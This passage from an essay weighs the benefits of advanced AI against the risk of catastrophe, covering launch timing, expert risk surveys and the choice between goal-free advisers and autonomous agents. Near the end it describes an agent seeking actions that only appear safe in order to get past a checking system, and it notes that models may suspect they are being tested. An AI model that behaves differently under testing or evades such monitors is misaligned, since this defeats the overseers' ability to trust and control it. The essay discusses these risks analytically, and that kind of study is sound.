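
exp(−∫ *δ*(*A*)/*s*(*A*) d*A*).

Faster progress lowers the total risk, because the world spends less time at each level of technology. But humanity survives in the long run only if technology eventually becomes much safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it could, because richer societies can afford to give up more consumption for safety. Risk might then rise for a while and later fall. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

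The argument works less well for AI agents than for technology as a whole, because it assumes that everything speeds up together, including the work that makes technology safer. In one of the paper's examples, dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve at their old pace, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. AI capabilities could similarly advance faster than regulation.

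Some risks also come from creating a technology rather than from living with it. If building the first superintelligence carries a 10% chance of disaster no matter when people do it, hurrying doesn't reduce that chance, and never building it avoids the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed on this kind of risk is unclear.

A further problem, raised in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), is that richer people can buy more safety only if they are still in charge. If an AI's values become fixed before anyone realizes that growth is making the world more dangerous, perhaps nobody will take the precautions that the argument relies on.

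### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom begins with a comparison like Jones's, but counts only years of life. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years to the original 40, that chance would have to be below 33%.

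Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting the 97% risk. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live 1,400 years. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that choosing the best timeline would require considering important factors that he leaves out.

His analysis of timing is more useful. On his assumptions, about one person in 40 dies each year before the launch, so waiting a year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than about a fortieth of its present value. If the risk of disaster is 20%, a year of safety research has to reduce it to about 18%, but if the risk is 5%, the research has to nearly halve it, to about 2.6%. The longest delays make sense when safety research makes fairly slow progress. If it is very fast, people don't need to wait long, and if it achieves almost nothing,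 they usually gain little by waiting.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after someone builds a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build such a system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. This plan assumes that developers can contain the system while they study it and that competition doesn't force them to cut the pause short. He also shows that safety tests help, since developers can launch early if the system passes and wait if it fails. But he assumes that the test results are accurate on average, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested, which could bias the results.

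In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out most of what people care about, including future generations and the grandchildren they hope to have. He thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, though Bostrom does discuss how people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch.

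The people who decide whether to launch AGI may be especially willing to take risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. If safety research makes launching less risky, decision-makers may launch sooner, which could cancel some of the benefit.

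### What experts expect

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from many countries to rate 24 kinds of risk over the following five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organizations and governments took no new precautions. They put the chance at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons development, and at 16.6% for an unsafe race between developers or countries. With practical precautions, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

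These numbers are less alarming than they sound, because a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths, severe damage to something like democracy, or a loss of $100 billion, which is less than the damage Hurricane Katrina did. The numbers can't be used as *p* in a calculation where *L* is the end of humanity. The study also didn't cover benefits, so it doesn't show whether the experts expect AI to make the world better or worse overall.

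In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question named humans' inability to control AI as the cause, the median in a different group was 10%. No one could consistently hold both estimates, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome.

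The survey predates today's agents, and people who are good at building AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects. But the survey does show that people can expect a good outcome and still be seriously concerned about a terrible one. By the break-even rule, a 5% risk is easily acceptable if *L* = 1 and about the most anyone should accept if *L* = 10.

### Do the gains need agency?

People might be able to get many of the benefits without building agents. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system without goals. One part would generate theories that fit the evidence, and another would answer questions by combining the theories according to how likely each one is. Suppose two theories about a new drug are equally likely, one that it is harmless and the other that it has a 40% chance of causing liver damage. Scientist AI would put the chance at 20% instead of picking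 one theory and presenting it as certain.

Building a system without goals would remove one source of errors in values, because the system would have no goals to get wrong. It could still make errors in understanding, and its users could still have bad aims. Someone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and having a simple program carry out the answers.

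In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) would allow AI agents some autonomy. They describe five levels. At the lowest, a model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and when to stop, and at the highest, it writes and runs its own code beyond any limits set in advance. After reviewing research and the marketing of current products, they conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control, partly because one mistake leads to others. They think systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of risk and benefit. This is a judgement about the kinds of harm each level makes possible, and they didn't measure how often those harms occur or how much benefit people would lose by stopping short of full autonomy.

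The economist Daron Acemoglu also prefers AI advisers to AI agents, for a different reason. Writing in Gulf Times, he imagines a company whose AI agent always refuses to pay more than the lowest possible price. If suppliers have no other buyer, they must give in. Once everyone has such an agent, each negotiation becomes a game of chicken in which neither driver will swerve. An AI adviser might recommend the same hard line, but a person could still back down. The harm comes from how the agents interact, even though each does what its owner wants. Acemoglu also thinks people need to make their own decisions in order to learn and flourish, so they would lose something even if agents always decided well.

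Critics of such proposals reply that people will choose agents over advisers because agents will perform better. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that an agent can decide what to learn and what to calculate next, which makes it more intelligent as well as faster. Amodei wants AI to go beyond analyzing data and act as a virtual biologist that designs experiments and runs them by controlling robots or directing people. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano indicates that there would also be risks in not using powerful AI while other companies and countries do.

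This reply is probably right about what the market will choose, but it doesn't show that most of the benefits need agents. OpenAI's model solved hundreds of mathematical problems without doing anything in the outside world. Amodei's example of CRISPR suggests that biology has been short of ideas. An adviser could have told biologists in the 1980s that a bacterial immune system might be useful for editing genes. People would still have had to do the experiments, which would have been slower than having agents do them.

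Whether the extra speed is worth the extra risk depends on *L* again. Suppose an AI adviser would bring 80% of an agent's gain with a fifth of its risk:

| | Gain | Chance of catastrophe | Average result if *L* = 1 | Average result if *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 0.4 | 1% | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| Agent | 0.5 | 5% | +0.43 | −0.03 |

The agent is slightly better if the loss is 1 and much worse if it is 10. A company choosing between the agent and an adviser would probably pick the agent in both cases, because the company would keep much of the extra gain and could lose no more than it is worth. Governments would therefore have to require advisers, or make companies pay for the risk, wherever the possible loss is very large.

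If people build agents anyway, Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI to estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause serious harm, and to block the action if the chance is too high. An agent with bad aims would then have to get past a checker that has no aims of its own. But the checker would have to understand the agent's plans and stay accurate even when the agent was looking for actions that only appear safe.
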